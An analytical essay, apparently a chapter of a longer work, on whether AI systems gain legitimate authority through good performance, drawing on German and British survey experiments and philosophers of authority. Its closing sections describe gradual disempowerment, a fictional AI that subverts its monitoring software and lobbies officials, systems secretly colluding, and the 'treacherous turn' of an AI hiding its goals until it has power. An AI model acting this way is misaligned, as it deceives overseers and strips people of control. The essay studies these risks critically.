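Nobody in the forecasting experiments had to obey the algorithm. Logg's participants consulted it, and some of Dietvorst's chose to rely on it for one kind of question, with their own money at stake. But when a government lets an AI system decide, the decisions bind everyone, including people who would have chosen a human decision-maker.

In April 2019, two of the three researchers who later wrote *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) tested how people judge the use of AI in political decisions. They showed 572 people in Germany a short text about the EU's annual budget and a chart of how it divides the money. Everyone saw the same chart, but the text described either politicians making the decision, an AI system deciding alone, or politicians passing an AI system's proposal. People rated the arrangement on five-point scales.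 The table shows how far the average for each AI arrangement fell below the average for politicians alone.

| What people rated | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' say in the decision | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Fairness of the process | −0.35 | No clear difference |
| Chance of reaching the budget's goals | −0.22 | No clear difference |
| Acceptance of the decision | −0.35 | No clear difference |

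When AI decided alone, people rated the process lower on every measure, including the results, although the budget was identical. When politicians made the final decision, involving AI lowered perceived legitimacy only on how much say citizens had. Politicians deciding alone also scored low on that measure, averaging 1.9 out of 5.

The text said that the AI would use all available data to deliver optimal results, but gave no evidence that it had ever done so, so the ratings of its results reflect expectations rather than a track record. The respondents were unpaid volunteers, and nearly 60% of them had a university-level education, so the averages may not hold for Germans in general.

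The 2026 study had a better sample and a more concrete scenario. The team surveyed 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022, with quotas for age, gender and education, and asked about a decision on where to put wind turbines instead of a budget. In one version an AI system proposed the sites, and in the other a citizens' council did. A regional authority made the final decision in both.

The council scored 0.23 points higher than the AI on citizens' say. The study detected no difference in how fair people found the process or how well they expected it to work. Its estimates are precise enough to make a gap of much more than a tenth of a point on either measure unlikely, so it is better evidence of a tie than most null results. The council was also a demanding comparison, since German planners do not routinely consult citizens' councils, and Lünich and colleagues think the gap on citizens' say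 might shrink against an ordinary planning procedure. The study did not test AI deciding alone, so it can't show whether the hostility of 2019 has faded.

They also told half the respondents that energy had become a weapon and a matter of national security, to test whether an emergency would make people more willing to accept AI. The message made no detectable difference. But Russia's war in Ukraine was in the news every day, so many in the other half probably already thought the same.

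### Getting the outcome one wanted

Whether an AI or a council had proposed the sites made practically no difference to how respondents rated the fairness of the process or their acceptance of the decision. Their opinions of wind power predicted both ratings far better. Among people with similar levels of trust in politics and in AI, those who were one point more favourable to wind power on a five-point scale rated fairness 0.48 points higher and acceptance 0.88 points higher.

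The link was much weaker for citizens' say, at 0.18 points. People may find it easier to judge whether anyone listened to them than to call a process fair when they dislike its outcome.

These are correlations, and people who like wind power may differ from others in ways the survey did not measure. But Lünich and colleagues cite several studies of courts with similar results, in which people who disapproved of a ruling saw the court or judge who made it as less legitimate.

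This limits how much authority an AI system could earn by performing well on a disputed question such as where to put a wind farm, because there is no agreed way to score the answer, as there is for a hurricane forecast. In the surveys that Lünich's team cites, half of Germans accept onshore wind farms in general, but only 35% accept turbines within 500 metres of their homes. If a system chose the best sites in the country, most people would think it had done well, but the families living next to the turbines would think it had done badly, and they would have the strongest reasons to question its authority.

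People may also judge mistakes differently in government than in forecasting. According to Lünich and colleagues, a 2022 study by Waldman and Martin found that human mistakes reduced legitimacy more than algorithmic ones, the reverse of what the forecasting experiments would suggest. One possible reason is that people suspect favouritism when an official gets a case wrong but assume a malfunction when a machine does. If that is right, Rama's joke about a country of cousins points to a real advantage of software, at least while people believe that nobody is using it to favour their relatives.

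### Better service, less control

Efficiency can raise trust and also make people uneasy. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, had 1,198 people in Britain read three scenarios each, about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail, in randomly assigned versions. In one version, officials did the work as they do now. In another, an AI system handled routine tasks and brought tangible benefits. The others described the same AI and benefits but added a paragraph about a risk: that the state would lose the skills to manage without the system, that people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

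| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | About 4.5 |
| AI with benefits and one risk | Below 3.21 | 5.36 to 5.43 |

Reading about the benefits alone raised people's trust in all three policy areas, but it also strengthened their sense that the country was losing control over important decisions, although nothing in that version warned them about it. When people also read about a risk, trust fell instead, and between 66% and 71% wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke's team fears a "failure by success", in which early gains encourage governments to use AI more widely until the public notices what it has given up.

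The rise in trust is hard to credit to AI specifically, because no version described human officials becoming equally efficient, for example after the government hired more of them. People may simply trust a government more when its offices work well.

The large effects of the risk paragraphs need similar caution. Respondents had just read that the state may become unable to function without AI, so when they agreed that the country is losing control, they may mainly have been repeating the text. No group read a matching paragraph about human officials, whose decisions can also be slow and expensive to challenge. Respondents who read only about benefits also reported more loss of control, and this smaller rise is more informative because their text did not suggest that answer.

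The team also measured trust in the government, which owned the system, but did not ask whether the AI should make the decisions. The government got credit for the good results in the scenario, much as the National Hurricane Center gets credit for forecasts that Google's model improved.

### Where people draw the line

Support for AI in government falls as the AI's power grows. König (2023), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, asked 1,115 Germans about six uses of AI, from routine paperwork to standing for election. Only routine administrative tasks scored above the midpoint of the scale. Support was very low for an AI that makes decisions in place of politicians, though about 10% of respondents still rated that use at or above the midpoint.

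Other polls seem to show far more enthusiasm. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, about half of the Europeans surveyed said they would like fewer members of parliament, with the seats going to an AI. Anyone who wanted a smaller parliament had a reason to agree, so the result may overstate support for AI.

König also found that general optimism about AI outside politics was by far the best predictor of openness to AI in administrative work. Good experiences with AI at work or in shops may therefore make people somewhat more willing to accept it at the tax office. The Albanian government hoped people would reason this way when it cited Diella's work on its services portal. Optimism mattered less than half as much for openness to AI in place of politicians.

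The kind of democracy people want mattered more there. People who value competing opinions and the chance to contest decisions were less willing to let AI replace politicians, as were people who want politics to carry out a single will of the people. People were more willing if they thought politics should give citizens whatever they currently prefer, or that politicians should be left alone to govern. All of these are correlations from a single survey, and the link with valuing competing opinions lost statistical significance when König combined the six uses into one scale.

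Contrary to expectations, people who want experts to govern were no keener than others on AI that replaces politicians. König suggests that they have human experts in mind, as Italians did when they welcomed Monti. Disappointment with politics also made little difference, so we can't assume that people will support an AI system just because they dislike politicians.

### Results that people only read about

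In the experiments on government, participants read about good results but do not experience them. Someone who spends a minute reading that an AI system has cut waiting times has not had a shorter wait herself, or spent an afternoon on the phone trying to correct a wrong amount in a letter. Wuttke's team noted in 2025 that direct experience of AI in government services was still rare, so most answers reflect what people imagine.

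This matters most for diffuse support, meaning attachment that outlasts bad results. If such support grows out of years of good decisions, a 250-word scenario cannot produce it. The collapse in trust after a paragraph about risks shows how people react to a warning about a system they have never used. People who had relied on the system for five years might be unmoved by the same paragraph, or they might be angrier because they had depended on it. Participants in the forecasting experiments did see real results, but only 15, and the algorithm had no power over anybody.

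A university could come closer to a real test by randomly assigning 2,000 students to have their requests for deadline extensions decided by either an AI system or the usual office for two years, with a right of appeal and the option to switch. Neither would need to make mistakes on purpose, since both would make some anyway. Researchers could then compare how many students switched after a mistake on their first request with how many switched after the same kind of mistake following several good decisions. They could also ask students whose requests the AI had correctly refused whether it should go on deciding. If students complained about the refusal but still said yes, their support for the system would rest on more than satisfaction with its results.

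## Does being right more often give a right to be obeyed?

An experiment like this could show whether students accept an AI system's decisions, but not whether they ought to. Philosophers of authority address the second question by asking when one person has the moral power to give another a duty simply by telling them what to do. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers the most promising answer for a system whose only claim to authority is that it gets things right more often.

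### Authority as a service

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out Raz's "normal justification thesis", which holds that someone normally has authority over you if you would probably act better on the reasons you already have by treating their instructions as binding than by deciding for yourself. Raz adds that the instructions should rest on reasons that already apply to you, and that they replace your own weighing of those reasons rather than count as one more consideration. He calls this the service conception, because an authority has its power only to the extent that it serves the people under it.

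Suppose the owner of a boat-hire business decides each morning of a 100-day season whether to let customers out on the lake. She wants to keep the boats in if the wind will rise above 20 knots, and to rent them out otherwise. A forecasting system would get 85 of the days right and she would get 70, and their mistakes are independent. The average season looks like this:

| | Owner right | Owner wrong | Total |
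|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 59.5 | 25.5 | 85 |
| System wrong | 10.5 | 4.5 | 15 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They disagree on 36 days, and the system is right on 25.5 of them. If she always defers, she gains those 25.5 days and loses the 10.5 that only she got right, so she makes 15 more correct decisions than she would alone.

She will probably remember the 10.5 days when she was right and the system was wrong, but overruling it whenever she feels like it won't help, because she is right on only 29% of the days when they disagree. If she overruled the system on 12 of those 36 days, picked at random, she would on average be right on 3.5 and wrong on 8.5, and her total of correct days would fall from 85 to 80.

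Her opinion is still useful. When she agrees with the system, they are right 93% of the time, and when she disagrees, the system is right 71% of the time. Her view should change how confident she is, but the system's answer is always the more likely one. This supports Raz's claim that an instruction replaces the subject's own judgement. Some critics think it irrational to ignore the facts of a particular case, and Raz answers that people should make exceptions only in clear cases. If on four days a season she hears thunder that the system has missed, and she is right on 90% of those days, overruling the system on them raises her total to about 88.

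But the count gives all mistakes equal weight. Suppose half the days are windy, and she and the system are each as accurate on windy days as on calm ones. On 18 days the system predicts calm and she predicts wind. The system is right on 12.75 and wrong on 5.25. If sending customers out in a strong wind is more than about 2.4 times as bad as losing a day's takings, she does better to keep the boats in whenever either she or the system predicts wind. Raz's thesis compares following an authority with judging alone, but here combining the two works better than either. She should then treat the forecast as advice, even though it is more accurate than she is.

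### One question at a time

On Raz's view, someone can have authority on some questions and not on others. The system's record, like the frost forecaster's, covers only one kind of question. It is no evidence about whether 20 knots is the right limit, or how many days' income the boat owner should give up to prevent one capsize. Similarly, an AI system that forecast economic growth better than any ministry would not thereby have authority over whether a country should prefer growth to shorter working hours.

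A system might one day build a record on goals as well, for instance by predicting which careers people would later regret. Raz's second condition, the independence condition, excludes authority over matters where it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. In the encyclopedia's example, government psychologists could direct a man to better friendships than he would form on his own, but he should still choose his own friends. The condition clearly rules out authority over marriage and hardly matters for the choice of a boiler, but people will disagree about whether it applies to careers or cancer treatment.

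Authority on this view also varies from person to person. A retired ferry captain who judges the wind correctly on 90 days out of 100 has no reason to defer to a system that is right on 85. This is a problem for states, which make rules for everyone on almost everything, and Raz doubts that any state has all the authority it claims. But he thinks states can gain much of their authority by coordinating people. The captain should obey the lake's rule about passing on the right, even if he would have chosen the left, because the rule works only if all the boats follow it.

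An AI system that routed traffic could acquire authority in this way. The reason to obey it would then be that everyone else does, and a system that everyone already used would have a better claim to authority than a slightly more accurate new one.

*Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's thesis does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. An economist may be able to design a fairer tax than the one parliament passed, but she still has to pay parliament's. According to the democratic theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, she owes this to her fellow citizens because they all had an equal say, and she would claim a larger one by refusing to pay. Her superior judgement entitles her to argue for a different tax.

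### A duty without a right

Meeting Raz's test does not by itself entitle someone to demand obedience. The philosopher Stephen Darwall gives the example of a client who would earn more if she simply followed her financial adviser's instructions. It would be odd to say that she owes him obedience, or that he may call her to account for ignoring him. Raz replies that a person can have a duty to follow instructions without anyone having a matching right to rule her. The boat owner could have a duty to follow the forecast, because her customers' lives depend on it, while the company that sells the forecast has no claim on her. So even the theory most favourable to performance does not give a successful system a right to be obeyed.

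Another example suggests Raz's test is too easy to pass. George, who opposes the Nazis, takes a job running their chemical weapons factory because he knows he will do it worse than anyone else they could hire. By following their orders he slows production, which is what he has reason to do. The Nazis seem to pass the test, yet they surely have no authority over him. Nathan Adams proposes that an authority must also be trustworthy and must recognise the responsibility that comes with directing others. For an AI system, that would presumably mean examining the people who build and run it, as Albanians had reason to do with AKSHI.

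### "What makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2007) accepts that a government can decide well or badly and that some people are better judges of this than others. He denies that this gives them any right to rule, and calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate on him comes mainly from his consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis, and expertise is a tempting one.

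Estlund argues that being right more often doesn't give experts a right to be obeyed, because people can reasonably doubt that they are experts. If the Catholic Church were right about God and morality, and being right were enough, Catholics could impose their doctrine on atheists by law. In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan on Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund pointed out that the argument is no better with economists in place of Catholics. He thinks a claim to expertise can justify political power only if it is acceptable from every reasonable point of view, including mistaken ones. He doesn't count crazy or vicious views as reasonable, such as the belief that one race may rule another.

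Caplan replied, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". This is a good objection to majority rule as such, but Estlund does not rest his case on numbers. He argues that if only fairness mattered, a coin toss would do as well as an election, since nobody has any influence over a coin toss and so everyone's influence is equal.

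Estlund models democratic authority on the jury trial. A jailer must not release a convicted man merely because he thinks the jury got it wrong. The verdict binds him because trials tend to reach the right answer, though they sometimes fail. Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people in the same way, because they come from a procedure that does better than chance and that people of very different views can accept, even if some more accurate method exists.

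This leaves a limited role for AI. A reasonable person can doubt that economists know what is just, but she can hardly dispute a public table that compares two years of wind forecasts with the measured wind. The claim that a system knows better might therefore pass Estlund's test on a question like wind speed. An elected council could then set a limit of 20 knots and close the lake whenever the system predicted stronger wind. The boat owners would be obeying the council, which chose both the limit and the system and could change either.

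### Brennan's case against incompetent rulers

Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, defends "epistocracy", in which political power depends partly on knowledge. An excerpt from his book *Against Democracy*, published by Bleeding Heart Libertarians as *Return of the Philosopher King?*, lists several versions. Better-informed citizens might have extra votes, or a body of experts might have a veto over laws. In another version, a lottery would pick several thousand citizens, who could vote only after training and discussion.

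Brennan agrees with Estlund that expertise alone gives nobody power over others. Brennan's sister-in-law, a dietitian, knows better than he does what he should eat, but she may not force him to eat it. He relies instead on what he calls the anti-authority tenet, which is that political ignorance or incompetence can justify keeping people from power over others. This does not give anyone else a right to that power, just as taking a drunk driver's keys to protect other people on the road does not give his passenger a right to the car.

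On this basis Brennan thinks the choice between democracy and epistocracy should depend on which would work better. He expects that some form of epistocracy would, but admits the evidence is not yet sufficient because nobody has tried the most promising forms.

Once some citizens lose their votes, the remaining voters make laws for them, and the excluded citizens can ask Estlund's question of what makes the others boss. They may also doubt the test that excluded them. Estlund argued on Cato Unbound that educated people may share other traits that distort their moral judgement. Researchers can control for known influences such as race, class and sex, but there may be others that nobody has thought of yet. Similarly, a language model's answers may be biased in ways that no benchmark measures.

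*Estlund on Epistocracy* gives a different reason why expertise might not justify power. Who makes the decision can affect which options are available. Suppose an AI system would always pick the best of three sites for a new school, but two farmers would each offer a better site only to a council elected by their neighbours. The council could then choose its second-best site and still do better than the system.

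Applied to AI, Brennan's argument mainly supports removing bad human decision-makers. If the staff of a benefits office make twice as many mistakes as a program, claimants have a good complaint against the office. The office could meet it by retraining its staff, using the program to check their work, or letting the program decide, and the complaint alone is no reason to prefer the last option.

### Knowing which expert to follow

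Daniel Viehoff's argument in *Authority and Expertise* (2016) does not depend on what reasonable people would accept. He argues that an expert's authority has to make up for the subject's own unreliability, so it fails if the subject is just as unreliable at finding the expert. Suppose two companies each tell the boat owner that their system is right on 85 days out of 100, but one of the systems is right on only 50. If she picks one at random and follows it, she can expect 67.5 correct days, which is fewer than the 70 she gets alone. She needs a better than 57% chance of picking the more accurate system before she can expect to do better by following it than by using her own judgment.

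She can solve this problem by writing down both forecasts every morning for a season before she relies on either. Citizens cannot easily do the same for rival experts on immigration or pensions. Viehoff concludes that either citizens have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts, or different citizens have reason to obey different experts, so no expert has authority over the whole country. The same problem would arise if one party's voters trusted one company's chatbot and their opponents trusted another's.

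Viehoff separates the question of whether competence gives someone a right to be obeyed from the question of who should fill an office. A harbour master has authority because the harbour needs someone to direct traffic, and it is sensible to appoint a good sailor. If the council mistakenly appoints the second-best sailor, other sailors must obey him and not the best one. Competence can therefore be a reason to choose an AI system for a task that an institution already has the right to perform.

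### Algocracy

The philosopher John Danaher modelled his argument about "algocracy", or government by algorithms, on Estlund's argument against rule by experts. In a 2016 article he argued that algorithms threaten the legitimacy of public decisions even if the decisions improve, because they can leave people unable to follow how decisions are made or take part in making them. He doubted that either resisting such systems or accommodating them would succeed without sacrificing other things people value about making decisions together.

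Danaher also discusses Raz on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2013), including a condition that the law must meet to make sense as a claim to authority. Its directives must represent, or people must take them to represent, some agent's view of how others ought to behave. A wind forecast does not meet this condition because it contains no view about what anyone should do. A Robodebt letter met it because it expressed the benefits agency's demand, although a program had calculated the sum. Advice from a chatbot is a harder case, since people may take it to express a view whether or not the software has one.

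*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a paper on generative AI and lawmaking, also starts from Raz. It reads him as holding that all authority has the same basic structure, whether it belongs to a parent, a government or an expert. A theory of expert advice could then extend to AI with little change. But the paper adds that legal authority also depends on the norms of a particular legal system. A better record does not change those norms, so somebody has to change the law, as Utah did when it created an office that could waive rules for Doctronic.

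### Whether people are owed an explanation

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, thinks competence answers only one of three questions about power. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks what someone uses power for, how they use it, and whether they have the right to use it. Good results bear only on the first question. Proper use requires limits, consistent rules and a way to challenge decisions, and the right to govern has to come from democratic authorisation. Lazar thinks people would have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator.

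Lazar argues that people can authorise power only if they can tell whether those who hold it are using it properly. Suppose a town lets a computer choose 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. A stranger then orders you to pick up a crisp packet and says he is a constable. Because nobody can prove that he is, Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him any authority over you.

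Governments that use AI therefore owe citizens explanations, but these need not describe the inside of a neural network. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out which rules the system applied and on what evidence, whether it treats similar cases alike, whether a trivial change to the input would have reversed the result, and who is responsible. Lazar thinks current technology can provide this. Some writers object that human officials don't know why they decide as they do either. Lazar replies that an official can show which procedure she followed and which documents she relied on without analysing her private motives.

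The opposing view is that reliable results are enough, at least when the stakes are high. Lazar discusses a version of this view by Alex John London, an ethicist who writes about medicine. Most patients would choose a treatment that works for unknown reasons over a less effective one that doctors can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain.

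Lazar grants the medical case but thinks it has three features that government often lacks. Researchers can test a drug in randomised trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors generally want their patients to recover. He contrasts medicine with a program that advises a judge to keep a defendant in jail before trial. Nobody can observe whether that defendant would have committed a crime if released.

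This point is stronger for individual cases than for whole systems. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, and lenient judges release more people without an increase in crime, the extra detentions by strict judges were probably unnecessary. Researchers could compare a program's advice with such evidence. The results would be rougher than a drug trial's, and they would not settle how much crime justifies jailing someone whom no court has convicted.

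Lazar also argues that relying on what we cannot understand makes us less free. He imagines someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do very well. She governs her own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The example counts less against a system with a scored record, because the horoscope works by luck. The boat owner can explain why she relies on the forecast even if she cannot explain the forecast itself, and she can stop when its scores get worse. Raz's defenders similarly say that a person can decide for herself to suspend her judgement on some questions.

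That defence works for her because she kept the scores and chose to defer. Her customers did neither. A taxpayer is in the same position as those customers when a program rejects his return, except that he cannot take his business elsewhere. He needs to know which rule the program applied, because a program with a good average can still be wrong about his return, and he cannot contest a mistake without knowing what it was.

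Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that decisions without understandable reasons look arbitrary even when they are correct, so a well-behaved AI system could still face a crisis of legitimacy. He means legitimacy in the descriptive sense, which concerns how power looks to people. His main example is social media, where platforms let far more people publish but the public still questioned why a few companies should set the rules for speech. Critics also blamed the platforms for real harms, though, so the example does not show how people would treat a system that performed well throughout.

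Abiri relies on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when officials explain them and treat them with respect. In the German experiment on wind turbines, people seemed to judge fairness mainly by whether they liked the outcome, which is a reason for caution. But the experiment did not vary whether people received an explanation, so it does not contradict Tyler.

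When nobody can explain each decision, Abiri would accept substitutes for those explanations. The operator could publish stable principles for the whole system, send short, plain-language letters when a decision has serious consequences, and let people appeal to an impartial reviewer who can change both the outcome and the rule.

The letters would be the easiest of these to fake. Abiri himself warns of "legitimacy-washing", and he cites a study in China in which putting a policy into legal form made people see it as more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship. A language model could write every rejected taxpayer a courteous, convincing letter unrelated to why the program rejected the return. An appeal would expose this only if the reviewer could rerun the case without the stated reason and see whether the result changed.

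## Could a capable AI gain power by being useful?

An AI system could end up deciding for people without any right to do so, as the frost forecaster did once the growers had no thermometers left. Some researchers who study the long-term risks of AI think governments and economies could gradually become dependent on AI in the same way. This could happen without anyone seizing power, and each step would look sensible to the people taking it.

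### From good advice to control

The argument has five steps:

1. An AI system produces good results that people can see.
2. They delegate more decisions to it and check fewer of them.
3. The people who used to make those decisions retire or lose practice, and nobody trains successors, so fewer people can tell when the system is wrong.
4. Going back to human decision-makers becomes more expensive than putting up with the system's mistakes.
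5. People then follow its decisions because of where they come from. It has authority in effect, whether or not anyone thinks it has a right to decide.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition drives much of the delegation to AI. A company that checks every AI decision by hand will be slower and more expensive than one that does not, and a state that relies on human planners may fall behind one that gives AI more power over defence or the economy. The paper predicts that "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not". A managing director who distrusts an AI system may therefore delegate as much to it as one who admires it, to match a competitor's lower prices. This makes delegation poor evidence that people regard a system as legitimate.

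Skills can decline before software is good enough to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". An 18-year-old who is thinking of becoming a tax accountant has to guess what the job will look like when she is 30. If enough students decide against it, tax offices will be short of accountants and will have to use the software even if it disappoints.

In government, formal powers could stay where they are. Politicians would still vote on laws, but "they may increasingly look to AI systems for advice on what legislation to pass", and AI might also draft and apply the laws. Officials might need another AI system to review the first one's work. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this shift "does not need to emerge from a deliberate scheme or power-grab" by AI.

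Governments serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and work in government offices, and those people can refuse. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies that used AI to police its streets might be in a similar position. At first it might have less crime, less petty corruption and better services, so its performance would look excellent while its citizens were losing the means to object if it got worse.

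This argument relies mainly on reasoning about incentives and on historical comparisons. The first two steps are already familiar from ordinary business software. The fourth step matters most, because without it people could take back what they had delegated, but it has the least evidence.

### What it costs to go back

Switching off an AI system is more disruptive when an organisation has kept fewer skilled people. Suppose a benefits office has 100 assessors who each decide 1,000 claims a year. It hands most of the claims to an AI system and keeps either 40 or 10 assessors to check the system's work. Some years later, the office finds a serious fault and switches the system off. We assume, generously, that each experienced assessor can train two recruits a year without falling behind on her own claims. The office can afford at most 120 assessors. The table shows how many claims would be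 waiting.

| Assessors kept | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 90,000 | 160,000 | 170,000 | 150,000 |

The office that kept 10 assessors would not clear its backlog until the twelfth year, so its managers might reasonably leave a faulty system running. Wrongly refusing 5% of claims would affect 5,000 people a year, which may look better than leaving 90,000 people waiting in the first year alone. An outsider might conclude that the office had forgiven the system's errors.

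Keeping the other 30 assessors is a form of insurance, and it becomes harder to justify as the software builds a good record. After five years without a scandal, a finance ministry will ask why the office pays 30 people to repeat work the software does well. The National Hurricane Center has avoided this problem so far because it runs its other models anyway and its specialists still write every forecast.

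There is little direct evidence of how dependent people already are on general-purpose AI. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had a short outage at the start of December 2026. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT was down* reported that complaints on the monitoring site Downdetector peaked at close to 1,500 and remarked that people had grown to rely on the service for their work. But most users could wait for the outage to end, so it is weak evidence of what they would do without ChatGPT for a year.

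### An adviser nobody wants to lose

*AI 2027*, a 2025 fictional forecast by the research group AI Futures Project, describes similar steps happening much faster. Early on, people make their AI assistants ask before buying anything. Over a few years, they start to allow small purchases without approval because the assistants have become more reliable and earned their trust.

Later in the story, an American company gives senior officials access to a system called Agent-5, which "wins more autonomy as it gradually proves its value to the administration". Within months it advises most senior government officials, who would feel disabled without it. By 2028 it still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always grant it.

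Agent-5 gives excellent advice and lobbies much as an ordinary lobbyist would, only faster and better, without hypnotising anyone. But it also pursues its own goals and has subverted the software that monitors it. This makes the story a weaker illustration of Kulveit's argument than it first appears, because deception explains some of what that argument attributes to incentives. A story also can't show that real officials would behave like this. Political leaders have often dismissed advisers who seemed indispensable, although the leaders usually had someone else to turn to.

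### Does trust spread, and who receives it?

Trust that a system earns in one field may not carry over to another. The hurricane model has authority over only one kind of forecast, and the Center does not consult it about evacuation budgets. If every system stayed that narrow, good results would lead to many specialised tools without giving any one system general authority.

General-purpose assistants weaken this objection because the same product answers questions about tax, medicine and contracts. A woman who has had two years of good help with her spreadsheets may ask it about her pension without noticing that she has no evidence of how well it handles pensions. Kulveit's argument also holds if trust doesn't spread from one field to another. The tax office, the hospital and the army could each delegate to AI because of its results in their own field, and together they would have handed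 over a great deal of power.

Another obstacle is that credit for an AI system's work often goes to the organisation that runs it, and a system that gets no credit would seem to gain no standing of its own. NOAA's administrator praised his agency's skill after the 2026 hurricane season, and respondents in Wuttke's experiment trusted the government more when AI improved its services.

A capable AI could still have influence without standing. If a minister signs whatever the system recommends, the system's output decides the matter, even if voters give her all the credit. But the company that runs the system can change its instructions, perhaps without the minister noticing. In that case the company, rather than the system, has gained power. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI may concentrate power among a few people but argue that much of it could also pass to the systems themselves, because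 AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee closely. That may be true of trading or logistics, but it is harder to believe of a ministry that decides 30 large matters a year.

### Rival systems

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman doubt that any single AI system would dominate the others. They think the contest would be between an AI that pursues its own long-term plans and people who use AI tools for shorter tasks, rather than the usual comparison between a powerful AI and humans without such tools.

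Barak and Edelman compare two ways of running a company. In the first, an AI adviser suggests a decision and explains how it should improve something measurable, for example that selling a product at a loss will raise market share. The human manager decides and sees what happens. In the second, an AI chief executive follows a strategy over many years that nobody can explain briefly and that works only if the company sticks to it, so the board has to trust the AI blindly. They expect savvy boards to refuse.

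This objection works well against the first step of the argument. A system can quickly build a track record on tasks that finish in days, but a ten-year strategy gives it one result in ten years, and that result is partly due to luck. Barak and Edelman add that the world is so unpredictable over long periods that extra intelligence helps less and less, as in weather forecasting. They point out that a leader who does very well at one organisation may fail at a similar one, and give the example of Steve Jobs at Apple and NeXT.

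In Swedish army entrance tests, future heads of large companies scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, and future doctors scored 1.2 above. This suggests that leadership takes less raw ability than medicine, but it is weak evidence about AI because the scores show who gets these jobs and cover only the ordinary human range.

Part of the 2022 essay is also out of date. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, had worked mostly in games. OpenAI now uses it to train its most advanced models and sells agents that, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, can "take on ongoing responsibilities".

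Their expectation of competition has held up better. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) drops the assumption in *AI 2027* that one company is far ahead, because several seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. In its new scenario, two rivals are only a month behind the leader. Dissatisfied customers clearly have alternatives. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), OpenAI brings in $10 billion a quarter, while its competitor Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in its latest quarter.

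Competition makes each system replaceable, but not necessarily AI as a whole. A haulage company can change its satnav supplier in an afternoon, but after ten years its drivers may be unable to plan a route without satnav. Kulveit argues that competition also pushes everyone to delegate to AI. Rival systems protect people best if they fail in different ways. If companies train their systems on similar data with similar methods, one system may approve another's mistakes. *AI 2027* describes a much more speculative scenario, in which the leading American and Chinese systems make a secret deal with each other.

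### People may object

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit's scenario because each change in it makes the next more likely and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects people to interpret what is happening, organise against it and sometimes reverse it. This reaction might even come before any AI system is capable of taking over. Depositors who believe that a sound bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and people who expect an AI takeover could likewise cause a political crisis.

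The English exam grading scheme supports his view, since public anger ended it in four days. Robodebt is a reason for caution, because it continued for years while its victims complained one at a time. Gradual delegation resembles Robodebt more closely, because it has no results day on which millions of people discover the same loss.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that companies that profit from AI will use their money to influence laws and public opinion, and that a state with capable AI could predict and prevent protests. This might make resistance harder in the late stages, but in the early stages people can still vote, strike and boycott. Jedlička's criticism therefore makes the outcome less certain but doesn't show that it is unlikely.

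### Why a clean record cannot settle it

The AI system described so far could be entirely well-behaved. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a worse possibility, the "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals once nobody can stop it. As LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* explains, cooperation would be the better strategy for such a system until it could take what it wanted or resist being switched off. The system could do this without ill will if its goals differed from ours and it understood enough to wait.

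A dangerous system of this kind would produce the same record as a safe one. The Bayesian reasoning about parking permits doesn't carry over, because it relied on flawed software making more visible mistakes, and this system makes no visible mistakes.

Suppose an observer thinks a new system has an 80% chance of being safe. She also thinks there is a 10% chance that it is clumsily unsafe and misbehaves visibly in 5% of months, and a 10% chance that it is unsafe but patient and behaves perfectly until it has power. The table shows what she should believe as months pass without an incident.

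| Months without an incident | Safe | Clumsily unsafe | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 24 | 86.1% | 3.1% | 10.8% |
| 60 | 88.4% | 0.5% | 11.1% |
| Unlimited | 88.9% | 0% | 11.1% |

The record all but rules out the clumsy system, but the odds between the safe system and the patient one stay at eight to one however long the record gets. The observer even becomes slightly more suspicious that the system is the patient one, because she has nearly eliminated the clumsy one.

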